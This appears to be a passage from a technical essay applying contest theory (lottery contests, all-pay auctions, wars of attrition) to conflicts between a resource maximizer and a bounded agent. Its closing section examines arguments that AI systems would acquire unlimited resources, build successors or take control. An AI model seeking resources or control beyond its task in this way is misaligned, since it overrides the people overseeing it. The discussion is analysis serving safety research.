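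The efforts in the table vary less than the payoffs. At any exponent up to 1.083, the maximizer spends less than 10 units and the bounded agent less than 1, so a modeller who is unsure of the exponent can still predict that both agents will spend little.

### When the formula stops working

The table ends at 1.083 because the bounded agent's payoff reaches zero there. Its payoff in the candidate equilibrium is $v(1-p)(1-rp)$, which is negative if $rp$ exceeds 1. Since it can always get zero by conceding, the equilibrium requires $r \le 1/p$, or

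$$r \le 1 + \left(\frac{v}{V}\right)^r.$$

This argument shows only that the condition is necessary. When $r$ is above 1, the first few units of effort do very little and later ones do more, so an effort that satisfies the first-order conditions might not be the best. *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests* (Häfner and Nöldeke, 2016) proves that the condition is also sufficient, because the only alternative worth checking is to spend nothing. In that paper's contest, both sides value the prize equally but one side's effort is more effective. Measuring each side's effort as a fraction of its valuation turns the contest here into that one. Nti had earlier proved a necessary and sufficient condition of this kind.

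With equal valuations, the condition allows exponents up to 2. With valuations of 100 and 10, the limit is about 1.083, only slightly above the exponent of 1 in the lottery contest. If a modeller ignored this limit and used $r = 2$ in the formulas, the bounded agent would spend 0.20 units for expected winnings of 0.10. It would do better to concede. But if it always conceded, the maximizer would cut its spending to almost nothing, and the bounded agent would want to compete again.

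Beyond the limit, therefore, at least one side must choose its effort at random. According to Sahm, the maximizer's chance of winning rises until the exponent reaches 2 and then stays constant, while expected total effort falls to 5.5 units in the running example. Above 2, expected efforts, chances and payoffs are those of an all-pay auction, where the bounded agent often spends nothing. Ewerhart (2024), in *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest*, proved that the two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomized strategies, so the prediction is definite even when both sides can randomize.

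For a single battle, an exponent of 1 or less guarantees an equilibrium without randomizing, however unequal the two sides are. But a war or a research race may consist of several battles, with the prize going to whoever wins most of them. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, found that guaranteeing such an equilibrium in these contests requires a lower exponent in each battle. With three battles, the exponent must be 1/2 or less.

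A bounded agent that always competes in a single lottery contest will sometimes withdraw from a best-of-three, because a small chance of winning each battle becomes a much smaller chance of winning the majority. Suppose the maximizer and the bounded agent fight three simultaneous lottery contests, and the winner of at least two takes the prize. If the bounded agent has a 9.1% chance in each battle, its overall chance is only 2.3%. By the formulas, it would spend 0.41 units across the three battles for expected winnings of 0.23, so it does better to withdraw.

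### Adding a third contestant

With two players in a lottery contest, both always spend something. With three or more, a player can drop out for good. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* gives a general solution. When each unit of effort costs one unit and player $i$ values the prize at $v_i$, its equilibrium effort is

$$x_i = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{v_i}\right) \text{ if } v_i > \alpha, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

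where $\alpha$ is everyone's total effort. The players' shares of that total must add up to 1, which determines $\alpha$. The rule for dropping out has a simple explanation. A player that has spent nothing gains $v_i/\alpha$ from its first unit of effort, so it enters only if its valuation is higher than what the others are already spending in total.

With two players, total effort is $Vv/(V+v)$, which is less than either valuation, so both take part. If two maximizers each value the prize at 100 and compete alone, each spends 25 units, for a total of 50. A third player that values the prize at 50 or less therefore spends nothing. At 60, it would spend about 5 units and win 9.1% of the time. The bounded agent in the running example, which values the prize at 10, would get back only a fifth of the first unit it spent.

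Two maximizers keep spending against each other whether or not the bounded agent takes part. In the two-player contest, by contrast, a maximizer that drives out its only rival no longer has a reason to spend, so the rival can come back.

Total spending rises with the number of maximizers, from 66.7 units with three to 90 with ten, and a newcomer must value the prize at more than that total to join. The second rival doesn't have to be a maximizer. If one rival values the prize at 100 and another at 11.2, they spend slightly more than 10 in total, which is enough to make the bounded agent drop out.

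A second bounded agent has much less effect. With valuations of 100, 10 and 10, total effort is 9.5, which is below the bounded agents' valuation of 10, so all three take part. Each bounded agent spends 0.45 units and has a 4.8% chance. Adding more bounded agents with the same valuation would never raise total effort to 10, so all of them would stay in, each with a smaller chance.

A maximizer might therefore do better by acting as two contestants. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* studies a coordinator that directs several players by telling them how much the prize is worth, and cares only about the chance that one of them wins. In the running example, the coordinator could make the bounded agent drop out by entering two agents that each value the prize at 100. But those agents would spend a total of 50 units competing with each other. If the maximizer had to cover that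 spending, it would end up with 50, compared with 82.6 if it competed as one player. The method makes sense only if the two agents' spending costs the maximizer little or nothing.

### Which conflicts fit this model

Jia and colleagues report that economists use contest functions to model advertising and patent races as well as lobbying, lawsuits and wars, and that the version with a decisiveness exponent is the most common. They suggest that one reason for its popularity, unrelated to realism, is that the odds stay the same when both sides multiply their efforts by the same factor, which makes the algebra easy.

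The same property can be used to test whether the model suits a particular contest. In the model, efforts of 1 and 2 give the same odds as efforts of 100 and 200. That seems reasonable for advertising, where firms compete for a share of the audience's attention. It is less reasonable where the winner needs a certain absolute margin, or where a certain amount of damage is enough to defeat the weaker side.

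In the lottery contest, a side that spends nothing loses everything to a rival that spends anything at all. Hirshleifer thinks this fits a war on an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay effective. It fits badly where the weaker side can hide, or where the victor gets tired or distracted, because the defeated side may then keep something. Even if nobody resists, the victor has to find the spoils and carry them off, and so may not get everything.

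For such conflicts, Hirshleifer proposed a rule based on the difference between the efforts:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x-y)}},$$

where $k$ sets how much each unit of difference matters. In Hirshleifer's example, one side values the prize at 400, the other values it at 100, and $k$ is 0.04. The first side spends 65.8 units and the second submits, but the second still keeps a 6.7% chance. The lottery rule with the same valuations predicts a similar effort from the stronger side, 64 units. Its prediction for the weaker side is quite different: 16 units of effort and a 20% chance.

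With valuations of 100 and 10, the difference rule can reverse both of the lottery contest's main predictions. If $k$ is 0.1, the bounded agent spends nothing, because a unit of effort adds at most a quarter of a unit to its expected winnings. The maximizer spends 20.6 units, about twice the bounded agent's valuation, and wins 88.7% of the time. It spends this much because the bounded agent might keep the prize without any effort, and only the maximizer's spending can reduce that chance. If $k$ is 0.04 or less, neither side spends anything and each has an even chance of winning.

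*The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, by Ewerhart and Sun, extends this result to any number of players with different valuations. At most one player spends anything when luck plays a large or moderate part, but some players randomize their spending when luck plays only a small part.

Hirshleifer argued that peace and surrender occur, and that the lottery contest and related contests cannot account for them. A weaker side giving up is evidence against a simple two-player lottery contest, but the explanation could be a third contestant, a fixed cost of entry, an exponent above the limit, or some chance that nobody wins. For the last case, Jia and colleagues describe a version of the rule that adds a constant $s$ to the two efforts in the denominator, as if an absent player had bought $s$ lottery tickets. In the running example, $s = 1$ is enough to make the bounded agent give up, and the maximizer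 then spends 9 units for a 90% chance.

How much the conceding side keeps helps to distinguish these explanations. If it regularly keeps part of what it stopped defending, or often loses none of it, the difference rule is the better model. If it loses everything, the explanation may be a third contestant, an entry cost, or a rule under which the bigger spender always wins.

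## Solving a contest in which the bigger spender always wins

If the bigger spender always wins, a small effort no longer gives a small chance of winning. In the running example, the bounded agent concedes at least nine times out of ten in the most plausible equilibria. How often it concedes depends on whether the winner spends everything it committed, as in an all-pay auction, or no more than the loser, as in a war of attrition.

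### Building the equilibrium from indifference

The all-pay auction has no equilibrium in fixed efforts, whether the valuations are equal or 100 and 10, because one side could always gain by spending slightly more or by cutting back. Both sides therefore randomize, and each does so only among efforts that give it the same expected payoff. This condition and the bounded agent's ceiling of 10 determine both strategies.

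Because the bounded agent never spends more than 10, the maximizer can secure a payoff of almost 90 by spending just over 10. Every effort it uses in equilibrium must do at least as well. Vartiainen (2007), in *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions*, shows that both sides' efforts must cover the whole range from 0 to 10. If the range started at 3, say, a side that spent close to 3 would almost certainly lose and would do better spending nothing. If one side skipped part of the range, its rival would have no reason to spend inside the gap, and whoever spent just above the gap could save by moving down.

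The maximizer therefore sometimes spends almost nothing, and this must still earn it 90. That is possible only if a tiny effort wins 90% of the time, so the bounded agent must spend nothing 90% of the time. Spending nothing gives the bounded agent a payoff of zero, so its other efforts must also give it zero.

Let $F_M(y)$ be the probability that the maximizer spends no more than $y$, and $F_B(x)$ the probability that the bounded agent spends no more than $x$. The two indifference conditions are

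$$10\,F_M(y) - y = 0, \qquad 100\,F_B(x) - x = 90,$$

which give

$$F_M(y) = \frac{y}{10}, \qquad F_B(x) = \frac{90 + x}{100}$$

for efforts between 0 and 10. The maximizer is equally likely to choose any effort in that range. The bounded agent spends nothing nine times out of ten, and the tenth time it picks an effort in the same way as the maximizer.

These strategies are easy to check. If the bounded agent spends 4 units, it wins 40% of the time, and its expected winnings of 4 equal what it spends. If the maximizer spends 4, it wins 94% of the time, for an expected payoff of 94 − 4 = 90.

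| | Maximizer | Bounded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of spending nothing | 0% | 90% |
| Average effort | 5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of winning | 95% | 5% |
| Expected winnings | 95 | 0.5 |
| Expected payoff | 90 | 0 |

Baye and colleagues credit this equilibrium to Hillman and Riley. In *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, Betto and Thomas (2023) prove that each auction in a wider class of two-player auctions has only one equilibrium.

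The bounded agent's average effort is only 0.5 because it usually spends nothing. When it fights, it spends 5 units on average, as much as the maximizer, and wins half the time.

### Why the maximizer's spending does not depend on its own valuation

The maximizer's strategy has to keep the bounded agent indifferent, so it depends only on what the prize is worth to the bounded agent. If the maximizer values the prize at $V$ and the bounded agent values it at a smaller amount $v$, the maximizer spends $v/2$ on average. The bounded agent concedes with probability $1 - v/V$, spends $v^2/(2V)$ on average and wins with probability $v/(2V)$. The maximizer's expected payoff is $V - v$, and the bounded agent's is 0.

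The table keeps the bounded agent's valuation at 10.

| Maximizer's valuation | Maximizer's average effort | Bounded agent's average effort | Bounded agent concedes | Bounded agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 90% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.05 | 99% | 0.5% |

A maximizer that values the prize more wins more often because the bounded agent concedes more often. Suppose the maximizer's valuation rose to 1,000 and the bounded agent still fought one time in ten. The maximizer would then spend just over 10 every time to guarantee a win, and the bounded agent would stop fighting. Equilibrium returns only when the bounded agent fights one time in a hundred, which is rare enough that the maximizer no longer gains by guaranteeing a win.

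Raising the bounded agent's valuation to 20 has a larger effect on total spending. The maximizer's average spending doubles to 10, the bounded agent's rises to 2, and the bounded agent concedes 80% of the time.

The prize matters as much here as in the lottery contest. If the power station and the maximizer compete for the ten units the station needs, their valuations are equal, each spends 5 on average, and each wins half the time. If the station cannot run without those units, the roles reverse, and the maximizer concedes nine times out of ten.

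Fighting may also damage the prize. In one of Betto and Thomas's models, an attacker's effort destroys part of the territory it is trying to take, which makes winning less valuable to both sides. If the two sides have equal costs and each unit of the attacker's effort destroys one unit of value, the attacker wins only 31% of the time. A station defending the ten units it needs would therefore win more than two-thirds of the time if the maximizer's attacks burned fuel at that rate.

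### When a third contender drops out

The bounded agent occasionally spends against one maximizer but never against two. This follows from Hillman and Riley's drop-out result, which is that when all valuations differ, only the two contenders with the highest valuations ever spend anything.

Suppose a third agent that values the prize at 5 joins the running example. To win, it has to outspend both rivals. If it spent 4 units, it would outspend the maximizer 40% of the time and the bounded agent 94% of the time, so it would win 37.6% of the time. Its expected winnings would be 1.88, less than the 4 units it spent.

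Dropping out is more common in the all-pay auction than in the lottery contest. For example, a third player with a valuation of 60 facing two maximizers with valuations of 100 still competes in the lottery contest but spends nothing in the all-pay auction.

The result needs a correction when several weaker players have the same valuation. Baye and colleagues found that any number of equally weak players can be active against one stronger player. They also found infinitely many equilibria, which differ in total spending. The difference is small when one maximizer values the prize at 100 and two bounded agents each value it at 10. Total spending averages 5.5 if only one bounded agent is ever active, and about 5.4 if both follow the same strategy. In every equilibrium, the maximizer's payoff is 90 and there is a 90% chance that both bounded agents spend nothing.

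### The war of attrition and its many equilibria

Suppose the two sides in the running example fight a war of attrition, each spending one unit per period until one quits. If the bounded agent quits after 3 periods, each side has spent 3 units and the maximizer takes the prize.

Unlike the all-pay auction, this contest has several equilibria, and the winner depends on which one is played. In one, the maximizer plans never to quit, so the bounded agent quits at once. In another, the bounded agent plans never to quit. The maximizer would then gain nothing by fighting, so it quits at once and the bounded agent takes the prize without spending anything.

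The bounded agent can threaten to fight forever over a prize worth 10, absurd as that seems, because it never has to carry out the threat. Even if the maximizer stayed for a while by mistake, the bounded agent would expect it to quit at any moment, and waiting one more moment costs almost nothing. Vartiainen sets aside equilibria that rest on such threats, arguing that they fail when players decide moment by moment and citing Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*. But that paper's theorems imply that in a war with no time limit, an equilibrium in which one side exits immediately can survive moment-by-moment decisions, whichever side it is.

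There is also a mixed equilibrium in which both sides fight. If the bounded agent waits a short time $dt$ longer, it pays $dt$. If the maximizer quits at a rate of $q_M$ per period, the wait wins a prize worth 10 with probability $q_M\,dt$. The bounded agent is indifferent between waiting and quitting only if these are equal, and the same reasoning applies to the maximizer. The conditions are

$$10\,q_M = 1, \qquad 100\,q_B = 1.$$

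The maximizer therefore quits at a rate of 1/10 per period and the bounded agent at 1/100. The bounded agent outlasts the maximizer with probability

$$\frac{1/10}{1/10 + 1/100} = 90.9\%.$$

The war lasts 9.1 periods on average, so the two sides together spend 18.2 units. Both have an expected payoff of zero.

A continuum of other equilibria lies between these extremes. Hendricks and colleagues show that one side may quit at the start with any probability, as long as both sides quit at the rates just derived if the war continues. Without a further assumption, the model therefore allows almost any chance of winning for either side.

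### Why the mixed equilibrium looks wrong

In the mixed equilibrium, the side with less to gain is more likely to win. If the maximizer's valuation rose from 100 to 1,000, the bounded agent would quit at a rate of only 1/1,000, and its chance of winning would rise to 99%. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, describes a smaller example of this result as strange and suggests that an immediate exit by the weaker player may be more realistic. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, calls the prediction implausible.

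The war of attrition has the same algebra as the all-pay auction, since each side's randomizing depends on its rival's valuation, but it has no ceiling on effort. In the auction, the bounded agent never spends more than 10, so the maximizer can spend enough to be sure of winning. In a war of attrition, the bounded agent cannot recover what it has already spent, whether it stays or quits. After ten periods it still stands to gain 10 by winning, and one more period still costs 1, so it faces the same choice as at the start. In the mixed equilibrium, the war has a one-in-three chance of lasting more than ten periods, by which time the bounded agent has spent more than the prize is worth to it. No amount of spending guarantees the maximizer a win, and its expected payoff falls from 90 to zero.

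The maximizer also has little reason to quit ten times as fast as its rival, because it is indifferent between quitting and staying. If the bounded agent came to expect the maximizer to stay longer, the bounded agent would leave.

### How a small chance of stubbornness selects a winner

Economists usually deal with the multiple equilibria by changing the game slightly. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1989), in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, assumed that each player might follow a specified irrational strategy. They showed that this can leave a single equilibrium, in which the weaker player concedes immediately. Being more impatient is one way to be weaker by their definition.

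In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) applied the idea to two people dividing a surplus, each of whom might be a stubborn type that never lowers its demand. An ordinary bargainer can imitate the stubborn type, and the bargaining becomes a war of attrition with only one equilibrium.

Suppose each side in the running example has a 1% chance of being a player that never quits, and neither side can tell which kind its rival is. Once the war is under way, the quitting rates are the same as before, 1/10 for the maximizer and 1/100 for the bounded agent, because ordinary players must still be indifferent between quitting and staying. But only ordinary players quit, so the longer a side stays, the more likely it is to be the kind that never quits.

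At a rate of 1/10, the chance that the maximizer is still fighting falls to 1% after about 46 periods. By then every ordinary maximizer has quit. At a rate of 1/100, the bounded agent would take about 461 periods to reach the same point. These times cannot differ in equilibrium. If only a maximizer that never quits could still be fighting after 46 periods, an ordinary bounded agent would know it could not win and would quit immediately. An ordinary maximizer would foresee this and would not quit just before then, which contradicts the assumption that it quits at a steady rate.

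The two times can match only if the bounded agent concedes at the very start with some probability $q$, large enough for the remaining chance to fall to 1% within 46 periods:

$$(1 - q)\,e^{-46/100} = 0.01.$$

This gives $q = 98.4\%$. The maximizer usually wins without spending anything. An ordinary maximizer's expected payoff is 98.4, compared with 90 in the all-pay auction and 82.6 in the lottery contest. If the bounded agent is still there after the first moment, there is a 63% chance that it never quits. The war can then go on for 46 periods before the last ordinary player gives up.

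Betto and Thomas explain why such a small change removes the other equilibria. In the original game, an agent that plans to fight for a thousand periods spends nothing if its rival quits at once. When the rival might never quit, the same plan carries a 1% risk of spending for all thousand periods. Each side therefore has a reason to limit how long it is prepared to fight, and the bounded agent can no longer threaten to fight forever without risking any spending.

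### What the selection depends on

The result depends on the two chances of stubbornness. The table shows how the outcome changes with them in the running example.

| Chance that the bounded agent never quits | Chance that the maximizer never quits | Who may concede at once | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | Bounded agent | 99.8% |
| 1% | 1% | Bounded agent | 98.4% |
| 10% | 10% | Bounded agent | 87.4% |
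| 50% | 1% | Bounded agent | 20.8% |
| 50% | 0.01% | Maximizer | 89.8% |
| 1% | 0% | Maximizer | 100% |

Because its valuation is ten times as high, the maximizer keeps the advantage unless its chance of being stubborn is below the tenth power of the bounded agent's. If both chances are small and similar, the maximizer's is well above that limit. But if the maximizer is known for certain to be rational, its chance of being stubborn is zero, and it must surrender immediately to a rival that has even a tiny chance of being stubborn. Gieczewski mentions this as an extreme implication of such models.

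The chance that an artificial agent is stubborn is hard to estimate. The designers of a power station might give its control system no way to hand over fuel, and a rival that knew this would put that chance near 100%. *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type* (Kambe, 2019) shows that a player who never quits need not be irrational. In its example, a group needs a volunteer, and one member may be unable to serve because a relative is ill. A bounded agent that cannot surrender may therefore win more often than one that merely prefers not to.

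The calculation also assumes that both sides know the valuations and the chances of stubbornness, that each period costs the same, that each side sees at once when the other quits, and that neither side runs out of resources. If both sides know that the station will run out of fuel first, it does better to drop out at the beginning because, as Levin points out, a player bound to drop out at a known later date is sure to lose.

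Other small changes to the game also favor the maximizer, such as a deadline after which a coin toss awards the prize. With a deadline of 20 periods, the maximizer would gain at least 50 − 20 = 30 by fighting to the end, so it never quits. The bounded agent would pay 20 for a 50% chance of winning 10, so it quits at once. A longer deadline has the same effect, because the bounded agent will quit once the deadline is near enough, and the maximizer always gains by waiting for that.

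Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, obtained a similar result for players who do not know each other's exact valuations. Myatt compared three changes: a deadline, a chance that a player is unable to quit, and a rule that makes the winner pay part of what it had planned to spend. In each case, the player who looked weaker beforehand quit almost immediately if the change was very small, and quickly but not at once if it was larger.

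Conditions may also change during the war. In Gieczewski's model, events raise one side's costs while lowering the other's, as when public opinion shifts during a protest. The model has only one equilibrium, in which both sides fight until conditions become bad enough for one of them to surrender. As the changes become slower, the outcome approaches an immediate win for the side with the higher valuation. The stubbornness models give the same result if the two sides' chances of being stubborn shrink at similar rates.

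*The absence of attrition in a war of attrition under complete information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2022) finds that, when strategies depend only on current conditions, mixed equilibria disappear if payoffs during the war vary randomly and the players would receive different amounts on leaving. But *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2022) constructs a mixed equilibrium in which two firms fight even though they would get different amounts by closing down. Random payoffs therefore do not guarantee that a war between unequal players ends at once.

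### Telling the two forms apart

The war of attrition and the all-pay auction differ mainly in whether a side can see its rival stop and keep what it has not yet spent. Hendricks and colleagues call a contest "noisy" if each side can react when the other moves, and "silent" if each commits itself at the outset. A siege is noisy, because the defenders stop using up their stores when the attackers leave, so the war of attrition fits it. If two agents each build a fleet in secret before a single battle, the contest is silent. The winner cannot recover what it spent on ships it turned out not to need, so the all-pay auction fits this case.

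Amann and Leininger (1996) report that economists have used all-pay models for lobbying, patent races and arms races, and the war of attrition for animal fights and firms leaving a market. Other modellers have treated arms races as wars of attrition, so the name of a conflict does not determine which model fits it. An arms race is closer to an all-pay auction if the weapons take years to order and build, and closer to a war of attrition if each side can watch the other's program and cancel its own.

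Many conflicts lie in between, and one of Myatt's models covers them. Suppose the winner fails to notice that its rival has quit with probability $\beta$, and then carries on spending up to the limit it had planned. With $\beta = 1$ this is the all-pay auction, and with $\beta = 0$ it is the war of attrition. In the running example, the indifference conditions give the bounded agent's chance of conceding at the start as

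$$\frac{1 - \beta^{0.9}}{1 - \beta}.$$

The chance is 93% if $\beta$ is 0.5, 97% if it is 0.1 and 99.4% if it is 0.01. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the chance falls to the auction's 90%. A modeller who is unsure which form applies can still predict that the bounded agent will usually concede, as long as the winner sometimes overspends. The other equilibria return only when $\beta$ is exactly zero.

Past spending also helps identify the form of the contest. In an all-pay auction, neither side spends more than the lower of the two valuations, and the winner has spent more than the loser. In a war of attrition with equal costs per period, both sides have spent the same amount when it ends, and that amount can exceed what the prize is worth to either of them.

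Total spending can be higher in either the auction or the war of attrition. Vartiainen compared the auction with the war's mixed equilibrium and found that unequal players spend more in the war if each unit of effort costs the same as the last. In the running example, the total is 18.2 in the war and 5.5 in the auction. But when Vartiainen gave two equal players a cost that rose with the square of their spending, the auction produced more spending.

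If the weaker side in an unequal war of attrition usually quits at once, most long wars will be between sides with similar valuations. The power station and the maximizer could fight such a war over the ten units that the station needs, which are worth 10 to each. If each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn, neither would concede at the start, and half of these wars would last more than about three and a half periods.

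## Checking what else the bounded agent could do with its resources

The predictions that the bounded agent spends little or concedes rest on the assumption that it gives up as much per unit of effort as the maximizer does. That may be wrong for an agent that has met most of its goal. A maximizer always gives something up when it fights, because it could have used the same resources to pursue its goal. A bounded agent with idle resources may have no better use for them than defense. It then gives up almost nothing by fighting, and the predictions can reverse.

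### When a spare unit has almost no other use

Suppose the best alternative use of a spare unit would add only 0.01 to the bounded agent's payoff. Winning is still worth 10, so the agent's valuation is 10/0.01 = 1,000, ten times the maximizer's. In the lottery contest, its effort rises from 0.83 to about 83, and its chance of winning rises from 9.1% to 90.9%.

| Worth of a spare unit elsewhere | Bounded agent's valuation | Bounded agent's effort | Maximizer's effort | Bounded agent's chance |
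|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.83 | 8.26 | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0% |
| 0.05 | 200 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 66.7% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 82.6 | 8.26 | 90.9% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 98.0 | 0.98 | 99.0% |

The agent's goal is the same in every row. As the agent gives up less by spending each spare unit, its effort approaches 100, the maximizer's valuation, but stays below it.

A figure as low as 0.01 needs a justification. The power station owns ninety units of fuel and needs ten more, so none of its fuel is idle. If it had fifty spare units, it would not need the prize. An agent can have both idle resources and a reason to fight only if those resources cannot replace the prize, or if it already holds the prize and is defending it. For example, the station might own steel and spare machinery, which it can turn into defenses but cannot burn.

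Steel that nobody else wants may still be costly to use. *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (2024) separates the cost of obtaining resources from the cost of assigning them to a battle. The station already has the steel, so obtaining it costs nothing. But if turning a unit of steel into defenses takes labor worth 0.05 to the station, the full cost of effort rises from 0.01 to 0.06. The valuation then falls from 1,000 to 167, and the effort from 83 to 39.

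Other threats can also give spare resources a use. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a standard Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide fixed budgets among several simultaneous contests. The payoff depends only on the contests they win, so players gain nothing by holding units back, but each unit sent to one contest is unavailable for the others. An agent with several sites to guard may therefore have a large surplus and still leave its other sites less protected with each unit it uses to defend one.

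### Spending a fixed idle stock

The formula for the lottery contest assumes that a player can buy as much effort as it wants. Suppose instead that the bounded agent has exactly 50 units with no other use, and that each further unit must come out of resources it needs, which lowers its payoff by 1. It spends all 50, since doing so improves its chances without using anything it needs.

The maximizer then chooses its effort $x$ to maximize

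$$100\,\frac{x}{x+50} - x.$$

The best effort satisfies

$$\frac{100 \times 50}{(x+50)^2} = 1, \qquad x = \sqrt{5{,}000} - 50 = 20.7.$$

The bounded agent therefore keeps the prize with probability 50/70.7, or 71%. It has no reason to add resources it needs, because the first such unit is worth 1 to it and would add only about 0.04 to its expected winnings. The agent would still spend all 50 idle units if they had some other use, as long as each was worth less than about 0.04 there.

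If the bounded agent has an idle stock $S$ and the maximizer values the prize at $V$, with $S \le V$, then the maximizer spends $\sqrt{VS} - S$ and the bounded agent wins with probability $\sqrt{S/V}$.

| Idle stock | Maximizer's effort | Bounded agent's chance | Maximizer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.6 | 31.6% | 46.8 |
| 25 | 25.0 | 50.0% | 25.0 |
| 50 | 20.7 | 70.7% | 8.6 |
| 75 | 11.6 | 86.6% | 1.8 |
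| 100 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The maximizer spends more as the idle stock grows, up to a peak of 25 units when the stock is a quarter of the maximizer's valuation. Beyond that point, the maximizer spends less as the stock grows.

The bounded agent defends each prize less well if it has to divide its stock. If two separate maximizers each threatened a different prize of this kind, the bounded agent would put 25 units into each defense and keep each prize half the time, compared with 71% when it has only one to defend.

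The stock also does much less good if the bigger spender always wins. Since the bounded agent will spend at least 50, the maximizer has to spend more than 50 to have a chance of winning, and above that level the two sides play the same all-pay auction as before. The bounded agent dips into the resources it needs only one time in ten, and the maximizer spends 55 on average. The 50 units reduce the maximizer's payoff from 90 to 40, but the bounded agent still wins only 5% of the time, the same as with no idle stock. A modeller therefore has to check the contest success function before assuming that idle resources will save the bounded agent.

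### How large a stock keeps the maximizer out

A player in the lottery contest gains by competing only if its rival spends less than the player's own valuation. So if the idle stock $S$ is at least $V$, the maximizer stays out. This is why 100 idle units protect a prize that the maximizer values at 100.

A defender may need fewer units than that if defending is easier than attacking. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of economic models of fighting, give a contest success function for this case. With the bounded agent defending and spending $y$, its chance in the lottery version is

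$$p = \frac{\varphi y}{\varphi y + (1-\varphi)x},$$

where $\varphi$ is the defender's chance of winning when both sides spend the same amount. Dividing the top and bottom by $1-\varphi$ shows that each unit of defense counts for as much as $d = \varphi/(1-\varphi)$ units of attack. The maximizer faces an effective defense of $dS$ instead of $S$, so it stays out if

$$d\,S \ge V.$$

The bounded agent's defense advantage times its idle stock must at least equal the rival's valuation, which is 100 in these examples. If the bounded agent wins two times in three at equal spending, its advantage is 2 and 50 idle units are enough. If it wins nine times in ten, its advantage is 9 and about 11 units are enough. If it wins only one time in three, its advantage is 0.5 and it needs 200 units.

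The stock needed to deter the maximizer also depends on the decisiveness exponent. With no defense advantage and an exponent of 2, an idle stock of 50 is enough, because a small attack achieves almost nothing and a large one uses as much as it is likely to win. As the exponent rises further, the stock needed rises back toward 100. When the exponent is below 1, no stock deters the maximizer completely, since a tiny attack always gains more than it uses.

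Deterrence is easier if the bounded agent can use part of the prize to defend the rest. Suppose the station already holds the whole stock of 100 units, needs ten of them, and can convert the rest into defenses. Each unit it converts strengthens the defense and leaves less for the maximizer to take. Once it has converted 50, the remaining 50 are not worth attacking, and the station still has five times what it needs.

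Full deterrence depends on the spare units having no other use. If each is worth even 0.01 elsewhere, an agent whose rival has given up would rather use some of them there, which would give the maximizer a reason to return. When both sides choose at the same time, they reach the equilibrium in the first table, with efforts of 82.6 and 8.26. An agent that can commit its defenses beforehand avoids this problem.

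### Whether an agent would pay any price for certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an agent with a very simple goal would find a use for all the resources it could get, because after meeting the goal it could always use more to raise the probability that the goal stays met. In their example, a superintelligent AI cares only about painting one particular car red. Once the car is red, the AI could use extra energy to check that it really is red, and build defenses so that nobody could ever repaint it. If it wants to protect the car until the end of time, it has a reason to gather matter to defend against aliens who might arrive millions of years from now.

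A small model shows when this leads to unlimited spending. Suppose a red car is worth 10 to the agent, and $z$ units of protection leave a failure probability of $e^{-0.1z}$, so that each unit removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. Another unit always helps a little, so if the agent has no other use for its resources, it spends everything it has, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

If a unit is worth $c$ elsewhere, however, the agent stops when the gain from one more unit falls to $c$:

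$$10 \times 0.1\,e^{-0.1z} = c, \qquad z = 10\ln(1/c).$$

At $c = 0.01$ the agent spends 46 units, and at $c = 0.000001$ it spends 138, so making resources worth ten thousand times less elsewhere only triples its spending. Spending grows much more if the returns to protection diminish more slowly. When the probability of failure is $1/(1+z)$, the agent spends 31 and 3,161 units at the same two values of $c$. The claim therefore depends on how fast the risk falls as well as on how little the resources are worth elsewhere.

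An agent that cares only about the car can still have a reason to limit protection, because protection can itself be dangerous. A robot that guards the car might malfunction and scratch the paint. If each unit of protection adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of this kind, the effect is the same as a price of 0.01, and the agent stops at 46 units. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the agent would also use resources to look for safer guards. That is plausible, but the search also has diminishing returns.

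A cutoff on probability would also stop the spending. An agent that treats a 99.9% chance of success as good enough needs only 69 units in the first version of the model. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Can we just make it lazy?*, argue that such a limit would not last. An AI that dislikes effort, or stops when the job is done, may find it easiest to build a harder-working AI to do the job, and it has no objection to doing so. This shows that a cutoff permits unlimited spending by a successor, but an agent indifferent between two plans has no particular reason to choose the one that uses more resources. Even a slight preference for using less would lead it to choose the other plan.

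The disagreement is then about whether training can produce and maintain that preference. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, accept that developers could penalize an AI for doing too much, but predict that the fix would be superficial. They think pushing toward a goal is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing a limited amount while also avoiding building anything that pushes harder. They base this on what they see as a recurring lesson of past research and give no experiment that tests it.

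Their stronger point is that smarter and richer agents achieve more with the same effort. Someone who claims no great ambitions might still accept a reliable genie's offer to wipe out malaria. In a contest, greater ability reduces the effort needed for a given result, so a weak preference can have large effects. Redwood Research favors meeting AI systems' preferences when this takes few resources, as a temporary safety measure, but it likewise expects that systems vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control.

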